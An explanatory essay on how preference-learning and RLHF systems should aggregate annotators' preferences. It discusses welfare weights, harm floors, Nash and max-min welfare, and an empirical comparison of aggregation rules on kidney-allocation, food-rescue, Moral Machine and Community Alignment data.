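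Payments can make honest reports of intensity worthwhile. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others. If the first of the three people claims −4 and so switches the result from A to B, the other two lose a combined 3, so the first person pays 3 to gain 2. The third person's honest +5 switches the result from B to A, so that person pays 4 to gain 5. The utilitarian option wins, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate. But the scheme requires money to be worth the same to everyone, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. In a consultation on kidney allocation, payments would give the most influence to those who could best afford them.

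## Should everyone's welfare count equally?

A strategyproof rule can use any weights that don't depend on people's reports, so strategyproofness doesn't determine whether the weights should be equal. Researchers usually assume they should be. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give every party the same weight but call this a normative choice, and Shirali and colleagues say unequal weights need a strong justification. The case for unequal weights depends partly on whether they apply to people's opinions or their welfare. A doctor's opinion about a transplant may deserve more weight than a layperson's, but that doesn't mean the doctor's welfare matters more.

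### The case for equal weights

The simplest argument for equal weights is impartiality. A unit of welfare is worth the same whoever receives it, so anyone who wants to count one person's welfare double must point to a relevant difference between that person and others. Being the developer's customer doesn't seem to be one. The best reply is that impartiality alone doesn't determine which differences are relevant. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off person is also impartial, provided they would do the same whoever that person was. Impartiality therefore requires equal weights only if each person's weight is fixed regardless of their circumstances.

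"One person, one vote" is more about power than welfare. People who must live with a common decision have a complaint if others had more say in it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that many people think majority rule gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they have further chances to win votes on other issues. But some people have an equal vote and never win, as would happen to the third person in the running example if the first two outvoted them on every question. The slogan also supports equal votes rather than equal welfare weights, and in the running example the two select different options. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI development.

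A more practical argument for equal weights is distrust of whoever sets them. With utility differences of −2, −2 and +5, B wins if the third person's weight falls from 33.3% to below 28.6% and the other two share the rest. A developer who prefers B therefore needs only a small adjustment, and outsiders generally can't work out the weights from the model's behaviour. Equal weights rule out such adjustments, but the developer still chooses the annotators, the questions and the scale of the utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about annotators: a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. Distrust is a good reason to reject weights that a developer picks privately after seeing people's preferences, but a weaker reason to reject a formula that the developer publishes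 beforehand.

### Weighting a judgment or weighting a person

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, designers can overrule an annotator who misjudges what the designers wanted. In the second, designers should take the annotator's evidence seriously even when they disagree with it, but only as far as the annotator is reliable. In the third, annotators have authority because of who they are, whether or not they are right.

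A developer who wants annotators to provide evidence about a medical fact should recruit doctors, and can treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. If the annotators are instead meant to serve as a panel with authority, the developer should recruit a representative sample and expect its members to disagree if the public does.

Expertise is a reason to weight judgments. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that more experienced evaluators might count for more, and point to a weighted majority rule that Nitzan and Paroush discussed in 1982. If a question has two possible answers that are equally likely to be right beforehand, and people err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The expert should therefore narrowly outweigh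 five laypeople who all choose the other answer.

None of this applies to the expert's welfare. In the linear form, facts about the options belong in the features, a person's values in θ_n, and the importance of that person's welfare in w_n. If a doctor finds that patient A would gain only 4 more years of life than patient B, not 12, the equal-weight decision in the kidney example changes from A to B. This correction changes the features but leaves everyone's values and welfare weights the same, including the doctor's.

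The separation is harder in practice because a single choice between two patients reflects both factual beliefs and values. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. For example, doctors could estimate how many years each patient would gain, and a representative panel could decide how much a year should count. Some judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful, may be harder to split into facts and values.

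Dependence between evaluators is also a reason to discount their judgments. Conitzer and colleagues observe that when some evaluators influence others, their answers are not fully independent. Suppose four annotators favour A because they repeat what they read in one article, while two others independently favour B. If the article and each independent annotator are right 60% of the time, the evidence favours B, although A has four votes to two. But if the question is what people want, the shared source is no reason to count the four as one person, because each has their own welfare at stake.

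### Correcting the labelling pool

Weighting annotators unequally can give equal weight to the people affected. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the annotators. To restore the group's 30% share, the developer multiplies the weight of each annotator in the group by 3 and the weight of every other annotator by 0.78. This violates anonymity among the annotators in order to count members of the population equally.

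The correction makes the average less precise. If opinions vary equally within both groups, 100 annotators reweighted this way give an average about as precise as 69 equally weighted ones. The developer must also decide which groups to correct for, and the few annotators from a small group may not resemble its other members. Reweighting also cannot include the views of a group that supplied no labels.

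Recruiting a representative panel avoids some of these problems. Conitzer and colleagues also propose training a model to predict a person's ratings from their characteristics, then aggregating the predictions for a simulated sample that matches the population. This method uses predictions to make up for missing labels, but the predictions seem likely to be least accurate for the people who supplied the least data.

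Some of those affected, such as small children and non-human animals, can't supply labels. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for them. The welfare of these children and animals may count even though their judgment has no weight as evidence, which is the opposite of an outside expert's position.

Deciding how many questions to ask someone is separate from deciding how much their welfare should count. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) distinguishes rules for how a policy should serve different parties from rules for how much feedback to collect from each. A developer may need more labels from people whose preferences are hard to estimate, but can still give their welfare the same weight as everyone else's.

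### Larger stakes and worse-off people

A sum of utilities already gives more influence to people with more at stake, since the third person's +5 contributes more than either −2. Giving these people a larger weight as well counts their stakes twice. Suppose six people prefer B by 1 unit each and one prefers A by 5. Total utility favours B by 6 to 5. If each person's weight is also proportional to their stakes, the total favours A by 25 to 6.

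The argument is stronger when the rule ignores how much each person has at stake, as a vote does, or when the utilities leave out the people most affected. In the kidney data, the respondents are not the patients. Giving some respondents larger weights would not address the concern of someone who wants patients to count for more, because the sum does not include the patients' preferences.

One reason to weight people's welfare unequally is that a gain may matter more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A utilitarian can reply that people who have less often benefit more from the same help, so adding up utilities already gives them some priority. This reply works better for money than for welfare, because a sum counts equal gains in welfare equally, while the priority view gives more weight to the worse-off person's gain.

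Giving extra weight to people with low U_n may not help the people whom defenders of priority have in mind, because U_n measures how well the model serves person n, not how well that person's life is going. A rich person with unusual tastes may have the lowest U_n, while a poor person who shares the majority's tastes has a high one. The extra weight protects people whose preferences conflict with the model's choices. Favouring the poor requires information about income or health that preference comparisons don't contain.

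### How a harm floor creates weights

A developer can also protect people without deciding in advance who needs protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise weighted welfare subject to a floor b_n for each person:

maximise θ_w · ψ, subject to θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for every n.

Here ψ is the model's impact, and θ_n · ψ is person n's welfare. The objective and the floors are all linear in ψ, and the feasible set has flat sides, so this is a linear program. If some feasible impact meets every floor, duality for linear programs guarantees that there are prices η_n ≥ 0 for which the constrained optimum also maximises

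θ_w · ψ + η_1(θ_1 · ψ − b_1) + … + η_N(θ_N · ψ − b_N)

over the whole feasible set, without the floors. The η_n b_n terms do not depend on the model. Collecting the rest gives

[ (w_1 + η_1)θ_1 + … + (w_N + η_N)θ_N ] · ψ.

This is an ordinary weighted sum with effective weights w_n + η_n. Duality also gives η_n(θ_n · ψ − b_n) = 0 at the optimum, so η_n = 0 for anyone whose welfare is above their floor, and only people exactly at their floor can receive extra weight.

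In the three-person example, a floor of −0.5 makes the best model choose A 75% of the time. If q is the probability of choosing A, the first two people each have welfare −2(q − ½), so the floor requires q ≤ 75%. The average over all three is (q − ½)/3, which rises with q, so the best model sets q to 75%. The floor lowers average welfare from 1/6 to 1/12.

To find the extra weight, note that a mixture can be optimal only if the effective weighted sum is tied between A and B:

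−2(1/3 + η_1) − 2(1/3 + η_2) + 5/3 = 0.

The two opponents of A must therefore gain 1/6 of weight between them. Their floors are identical, so the equation does not determine how they share it, though an equal split is natural. The table shows what happens as the floor rises:

| Common floor | Probability of A | First and second person's welfare | Third person's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
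| −1 or lower | 100% | −1 | +2.5 | 0.167 |
| −0.75 | 87.5% | −0.75 | +1.875 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | 75% | −0.5 | +1.25 | 0.083 |
| −0.25 | 62.5% | −0.25 | +0.625 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible common floor is 0, which requires a coin flip because any other probability leaves somebody worse off. The extra weight also measures how fast average welfare falls as the common floor rises. Raising the floor by 0.1 lowers average welfare by a sixth of that, or about 0.017. With several kinds of question, the rate of loss can increase as floors rise, because the concessions that lower average welfare least for a given rise in the floor come first.

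The weights alone are not enough to train the model. At the effective weights above, A and B are tied, so every value of q from 0 to 100% gives the same weighted sum. Using that sum as a logistic score would give 50%, not 75%. The developer still needs the floor to select the right mixture, which here requires a fitted score difference of log 3, or about 1.1.

If everyone has the same starting weight and the same floor, the rule is still anonymous even though its effective weights are unequal. A defender of equal treatment can therefore accept it without accepting permanent privileges for anyone. But a common floor needs a common unit, since −0.5 means something different when a person's utility changes scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limiting each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could gain. With a fraction of one half, the model in the example again chooses A 75%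 of the time. Rescaling someone's utility doesn't change which probabilities these limits, or a floor of 0, allow, but it can change which option has the higher average welfare. If the third person's +5 became +2.5, B would have the higher total and the model would choose A only 25% of the time.

Floors can protect the wrong things. A person who strongly wants others to be treated badly may fall to the floor when the model treats those others well, and the rule then gives that person extra weight. The kidney respondents are judging other people's claims, so a floor protects them from having their moral views overridden rather than from being denied a transplant.

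Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a milder protection, based on "public spirit", that allows a personal loss when the social gain is large enough. For each person, (1 − γ) times the loss must not exceed γ times the gain in average welfare, where γ is a parameter between 0 and 1. Moving from the coin flip to A gives each opponent a loss six times the gain in average welfare. The rule therefore permits A only if γ is at least 6/7, and otherwise keeps the coin flip.

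### Max-min and Nash welfare

Raising a common floor as far as possible gives max-min welfare, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. Nash welfare instead maximises the product of everyone's welfare. Zhong and colleagues place both in one family with the ordinary average. For positive welfare levels v_1, …, v_M, the family is

W_a = ( (v_1^a + … + v_M^a) / M )^(1/a).

Setting a = 1 gives the average. As a approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes by the product of individual welfares. As a falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) instead uses a parameter that rises with aversion to inequality, where 0 gives the sum, 1 gives Nash welfare and infinity gives max-min.

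The kidney respondents show the differences. All three rules choose B in the second kind of case, but they treat the first kind differently:

| Rule | Probability of A in the first kind of case | First respondent's welfare | Second respondent's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 100% | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Nash welfare | 96% | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Max-min welfare | 82% | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

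Nash welfare also gives people effective weights. A small gain to person n raises the logarithm of the product by that gain divided by U_n, so each person's weight is proportional to 1/U_n. Here the weights are 36% for the first respondent and 64% for the second, whose U_n is lower.

If the second respondent's utilities are doubled, the sum selects B in both kinds of case, because that respondent now counts twice as much. Max-min instead always selects A in the first kind, because the second respondent now looks better off. Nash welfare selects the same options as before, because doubling one factor doubles every product. This is an advantage when nobody knows how to compare units of utility between people.

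A rule that favors the worst off can end up depending on one person's welfare. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if one person has welfare of 0, both the minimum and the product are 0, however well off everyone else is. The paper studies algorithms that must limit how much any individual's data affects the output, so it uses the sum instead. Noisy preference data raises a similar problem, because one badly estimated parameter can determine who appears worst off.

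Egalitarian rules also need more informative data. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot show which of two responses such a rule should prefer, because a population that is indifferent between them produces the same labels as one that is evenly polarised.

Nash and max-min welfare can favor a compromise even when every option has the same total welfare. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two equal parties value three options at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so the totals are equal and the preference labels split evenly on every pair of options. Both rules select the middle option if the model must always give the same answer. But tossing a coin between the extremes also gives each party ½ on average, so the compromise is better only if the rule is applied to the actual outcome, as in *When to Ask a Question*, instead of to expected welfare.

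### What comparisons allow a rule to use

Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data rule out both alternatives to a sum. Comparisons reveal only differences, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged. The table describes the same three people twice, with different constants:

| Utilities for A | Utilities for B | Lowest utility | Product | Sum |
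|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 3, 3, 2 | B, by 2 to 1 | B, by 18 to 7 | A, by 9 to 8 |
| 8, 8, 6 | 10, 10, 1 | A, by 6 to 1 | A, by 384 to 100 | A, by 22 to 21 |

The differences are −2, −2 and +5 in both rows, so no number of comparisons could show which row is correct. The answer under max-min or Nash welfare nevertheless depends on the row, while the answer under the sum is the same in both.

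Their Proposition 3.1 generalises this. Suppose a rule gives each response a score f(r), where r is the list of everyone's utilities for that response. Training with the usual drift penalty depends on differences between scores. For its solution to stay the same whatever constants c we add, those differences must stay the same too:

f(r + c) − f(q + c) = f(r) − f(q), for any lists r, q and c.

Setting c = −q gives f(r − q) − f(0) = f(r) − f(q). If g(r) = f(r) − f(0), then g(r − q) = g(r) − g(q), so g is additive. A continuous additive function is linear, so f is a weighted sum plus a constant. This requires responses to vary enough for the utilities to take any values.

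Shirali and colleagues state the proposition for rules that only have to rank responses consistently, and this version is slightly too strong. The exponential of a sum also ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are, but it still selects the response with the highest sum, so the exception does not extend to max-min or Nash welfare. The proposition also allows unequal weights, so Shirali and colleagues' preference for the plain average is a separate moral judgment.

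The natural reply is to fix a common zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as a gain over a coin flip between the options, so adding a constant to both options' utilities does not change the gain. Comparison data then determine the max-min choice. This does not contradict the proposition, which covers only rules that score each response using the utilities for that response alone. A gain over a coin flip also depends on the other option. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside their proposition for the same reason.

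So the reply works, but the choice of zero now does a great deal of the work. The table shows the probability of choosing A in the three-person example under different zeros. (Nash welfare considers only models that leave nobody below zero.)

| What counts as zero | Max-min welfare | Nash welfare | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Each person's worse option | 29% | 33% | 100% |
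| A coin flip | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Each person's better option | 71% | Undefined | 100% |
| Always choosing A | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers use different zero points. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark based on two-player games, measures Nash welfare from each player's lowest payoff. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward to make all values positive. They acknowledge that this constant cancels out of every comparison but can change which policy maximises welfare. Suppose one option gives two parties 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.4 each. Nash welfare selects the second option if the constant is 0.5 and the first if it is 1. Adding constants affects max-min only if they differ between people.

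A coin flip is a reasonable zero when there are two options and flipping a coin would settle the dispute fairly. With more options, the value of a random choice depends on which options are listed. For example, we could add an option C to the three-person example that the first two people value 1 less than B and the third values 9 less than B. Everyone prefers B to C, so no sensible model would choose C. But a random choice among the three options is so bad for the third person that max-min always selects B. It is hard to say what a random choice would mean for a chatbot, which could produce almost any text.

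Even with a common zero, max-min also depends on the units, as the kidney example showed. So comparison data can support egalitarian rules only after someone makes moral choices that the data cannot settle. Summing welfare requires fewer of these choices because it needs common units but no common zero.

### Who may set the weights and floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. If nobody chooses the weights, the make-up of the labelling pool still sets them implicitly. Zhong and colleagues also take the list of parties, their weights and the admissible preferences as given.

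Coyne's account of authority offers a partial answer. Being hired by a company does not give a single annotator authority over anybody. A random or representative group might have some, if the developer also agrees to follow its decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and the developer to a government that sets up an independent agency. But the developer writes the questions and can withdraw its consent at will, so the group is not very independent.

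If the people affected vote on the floor, they may only repeat their original dispute. In the three-person example, the first two people do best with a floor of 0 and the third does best with none, so a majority would choose 0 and the model would flip a coin. The vote is more useful if people choose a floor for thousands of future questions before they know who will need it. Their choice then depends less on self-interest and more on their attitude to risk. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three would expect welfare of 1/6 without a floor and 1/12 with a floor of −0.5. A person who cares only about the expected result would reject that floor, while one who mainly wants to avoid the worst result would accept it.

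## Welfare under different rules on real preference data

Whether a welfare floor is worth having depends on how many people need it and how much it reduces everyone else's welfare. Invented examples can't settle this, because they show that a rule can go wrong but not how often it does. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on four sets of real choices. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each question lost between 16% and 42% of the best achievable welfare, far less than in the worst case. But these figures depend on preferences fitted to people's answers, and only the kidney data contain enough answers per person to make the fitted preferences reliable.

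### Four sets of choices

In the kidney data, the five attributes of each patient are years of life gained, years of waiting, elderly dependents, obesity and weekly working hours. The second dataset comes from 412 Food Rescue, which redistributes donated food. Nineteen of its stakeholders chose which of two recipients should get a donation, given seven features such as poverty, distance and previous donations. The third is the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people face trolley problems, choosing between two groups drawn from 20 types of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs. The fourth is Community Alignment, from which the researchers kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses, about two thirds of the total.

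The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's choices, penalizing large parameters, and treated the result as that person's θ_n. They assumed that a deployed model would face the same questions as in the dataset, which let them compute the set of feasible impacts exactly. They compared four rules: the utilitarian optimum, pooled training, a random dictatorship in which everyone is equally likely to decide, and the utilitarian sum with a floor on each person's welfare. A precision parameter scales everyone's utilities equally, so people choose more consistently as it rises.

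### What a random dictatorship loses

The study reports the loss from the random dictatorship beside the average majority margin. The margin on each question is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, so if 83% favour A and 17% favour B, it is 0.66. The third column below, added for comparison, is one minus the margin.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | One minus the margin | Welfare lost |
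|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 34% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 40% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 0.52 | 48% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 59% | 41.8% |

The loss falls as the majority margin rises. Suppose a share p of people favour the option with the higher average utility, and let g be the difference in average utility between the two options. The random dictatorship picks the better option with probability p, so its expected gain over a coin flip is g(p − ½), compared with g/2 for the benchmark. It therefore achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of the benchmark's gain on that question. This fraction is the majority margin, with a minus sign if the majority favours the worse option. Over all questions, the fraction achieved is the average of these signed margins, weighted by g.

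If majorities always favoured the better option and were no larger on important questions than on trivial ones, the loss would equal one minus the average margin. The losses are smaller than this in all four datasets, so larger majorities tend to occur on questions where the options differ more in average utility.

The same formula limits how often a majority can oppose the utilitarian choice. Questions where it does so add nothing to the fraction kept, or reduce it, so weighted by g they can make up at most 15.7% of the kidney questions and at most 41.8% of the Moral Machine questions. The rest of the loss occurs because the rule sometimes follows the minority when the majority favours the better option. If majorities never opposed the utilitarian choice, always following them would recover the whole loss.

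Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to the kind of disagreement in the data. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agree on whether a feature counts for or against an option but differ on how much it counts. In the other two, many people disagree on which way a feature counts. This explanation doesn't fit the order of the results very well, since the loss is larger for 412 Food Rescue than for Community Alignment. People can agree on which way every feature counts and still make opposite choices, as the two kidney respondents in the earlier examples sometimes do.

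### Why the losses also apply to pooled training

Pooled training is equivalent to copying a randomly drawn labeller. It is therefore the same as this random dictatorship when labellers always pick the option they favour and each supplies an equal share of the labels on every question. Under these conditions, the losses in the table also apply to pooled training, as long as the mix of questions is the same in training and in use and the model answers with its fitted probabilities.

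Real annotators don't meet these conditions. They sometimes pick the option they like less, and in Community Alignment different people answer different questions. The study also computes a pooled model directly, but reports its average welfare only in plots.

In those plots, individual welfare at high precision varies much more under the pooled model than under the random dictatorship, although the two rules should converge under the theorem. The plotted model presumably breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The label shares may differ between questions, or raising the precision may also make the fitted model more decisive. Either way, 26.0% is not a measurement of the loss from ordinary pooled training on Community Alignment.

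### Who does worse than a coin flip

In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators have negative welfare under each of the utilitarian optimum, pooled training and the random dictatorship. The gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens as choices become more consistent. At high precision, welfare varies least under the random dictatorship in all four datasets, probably because it mixes answers on contested questions, which keeps both gains and losses small. The study shows the distribution of welfare under each rule only in plots and does not report what share of people are harmed.

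The researchers plot the results for three welfare floors but do not give figures for the loss in average welfare. They report that the loss comes from a small number of annotators who are exactly at their floor.

To find these people, the researchers calculate how each person's presence in the data changes everyone else's welfare. Suppose 99 people value A over B by 1 unit, and one person values B over A by 2. The utilitarian model always picks A, which gives each of the 99 a welfare of 0.5 and the other person −1. A welfare floor of −0.5 lowers the probability of A to 75% and halves the welfare of the 99, to 0.25 each. Without that one person in the data, the model would go back to always picking A.

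By this measure, protecting this person greatly reduces the welfare of the rest. A defender of floors can reply that any protection for a minority has this effect, and that the minority did not cause the disagreement. A more practical worry is that the person's strong preference may be a fitting error, in which case 99 people lose half their welfare and no one is protected.

A fixed floor also tends to protect people with large fitted utilities first, because they have the most to lose in those units. The researchers therefore tried a floor that limits each person's loss to 5% of the most they could gain. Protecting a small group again accounted for almost all of the loss to others.

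### How reliable the fitted preferences are

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the fits on held-back choices. They also split each person's comparisons into two random halves, used each half to estimate how each person's presence affects every other person, and correlated the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the halves agree perfectly.

| Dataset | People in the prediction test | Comparisons per person | Comparisons per feature | Choices predicted correctly | Agreement between halves |
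|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 96 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 19 | 45 | 6.4 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 3.8 | 74.5% | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 3.5 | 60.1% | 0.08 |

Both measures fall as the number of comparisons per feature falls. Each half uses only half the data, so the full estimates are somewhat better than the last column suggests. A standard correction raises 0.39 to about 0.56 and 0.08 to about 0.15. Even so, the Moral Machine data give almost no information about which individuals make which others worse off, and the Community Alignment data give only a rough picture.

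Errors in the fits can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose everyone favours the same option on every question, but errors reverse a fifth of the fitted votes at random. The margin would then be 0.6, and the random dictatorship would appear to lose 40% of the available welfare although nobody disagrees. The Moral Machine has the least accurate fits and the largest loss, so fitting errors could account for much of its 41.8%. The kidney figure of 15.7% is more reliable, because the linear model predicted 89.9% of the answers to repeated questions in that dataset, and the respondents' own inconsistency limits any model to 93.1%.

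The researchers also recomputed their results with the squared features mentioned earlier, and estimated how much welfare a developer would lose by assuming linear utilities if the curved ones were correct. The loss was 1.1% for kidney allocation, 0.9% for 412 Food Rescue, 1.7% for the Moral Machine and 4.0% for Community Alignment. On the kidney data, adding the squares improved the fit but did not change who was best off or worst off.

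This is good evidence that curvature matters little for average welfare. The effects of one person on another were less stable, with a correlation of only 0.47 between the two versions on Community Alignment. The researchers point out that redrawing the data changes these effects just as much, so the instability is not due to the linear model. But the estimates are still too unstable to identify particular annotators who lower other people's welfare.

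### What the Community Alignment features capture

Adding squared terms can't reveal a consideration that is missing from the features. This matters most for Community Alignment, where the features come from a language model, using a method described in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). The language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, groups the reasons into named dimensions, and judges which option scores higher on each. A second model represents each text as 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the direction in that space that best matches each dimension.

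For chatbot responses, the method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance. Together they captured 6.2% of the variation between responses, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would capture.

A low figure may be acceptable, because readers may not care about most of the ways two texts differ. In experiments with about 900 people, the method's dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation between moral dilemmas or films, but they predicted choices at least as well as the directions that capture the most variation. The researchers ran no such experiment on chatbot responses. If most of the 15 dimensions concern style, an annotator who counts as harmed may just be getting longer answers than they like, and the method could miss a conflict over religion. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 dimensions are enough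 in practice.

### The scale and the sample

The welfare figures use fitted utilities without rescaling, so they give extra weight to people who answer consistently, whatever the value of the precision parameter. This is especially a problem for the claim that kidney and food respondents differ mainly in how strongly they feel, since some of them may just have answered more carefully. Rescaling people's utilities would change the benchmark and therefore the reported losses, but not the majority margins, which depend only on which option each person favours.

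The penalty on large parameters reduces the influence of people who answered fewer questions. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a single feature, someone's true parameter is 1, and their answers match the logistic probabilities exactly. If each comparison is counted twice, as in the study's Community Alignment fits, the estimated parameter is about 0.89 from 20 comparisons and 0.99 from 200. The study's "equal weights" therefore slightly favour the most prolific annotators. The third of annotators with fewer than 20 responses have no weight.

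None of the four groups clearly represents the people a deployed model would affect. The kidney respondents are not the patients, and the Moral Machine sample leaves out people who answered only a few dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues hired the Community Alignment annotators through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but those who answered enough questions for the welfare study may not be the same people.

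Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the expected welfare loss from using a sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of people sampled. If preferences vary equally in both samples, the bound for 19 people is about 11 times the bound for 2,387. The bound assumes a random sample from the affected population, so it doesn't cover losses from asking the wrong people.

No other group seems to have replicated this work yet. The researchers have published their code, and three of the datasets are public, so others could repeat most of it. The food data are private, and the researchers used them with permission.

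### Which datasets identify their annotators

A study like this is possible only if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset with two others:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Labels linked to annotators? | Median comparisons per annotator |
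|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous code and a detailed profile of the participant who gave it. Participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated each response on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. PRISM therefore records how much better participants rated one response than another, which comparisons alone don't show. Two people may still give different scores to responses they value equally, and participants could exaggerate if the scores determined how a model behaves.

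PRISM's main limitation for individual weighting is how little data it has per person. At least half of its participants would fall short of the 20-response threshold that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. With 15 features, the median participant supplies just over one comparison per feature, compared with 96 in the kidney data. A developer could still estimate preferences for groups, or use fewer features.

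Each prompt in PRISM also has only one annotator, so any comparison between two participants depends on the features being right. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. DICES, a narrower dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, also records individual ratings from several people for each conversation.

The annotators of HH had very unequal influence. Citing Anthropic's 2022 description of the data, Zhang and colleagues note that most of the comparisons came from just 28 of the 115 annotators. On average, each of the 28 supplied more than 1.8% of the labels, and each of the other 87 supplied less than 0.6%. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about the same size, had 28 annotators in total and, like HH, includes only aggregated preferences. These figures describe two public research datasets, and an outsider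 can't infer from them how a company weights annotators in the models it deploys today.
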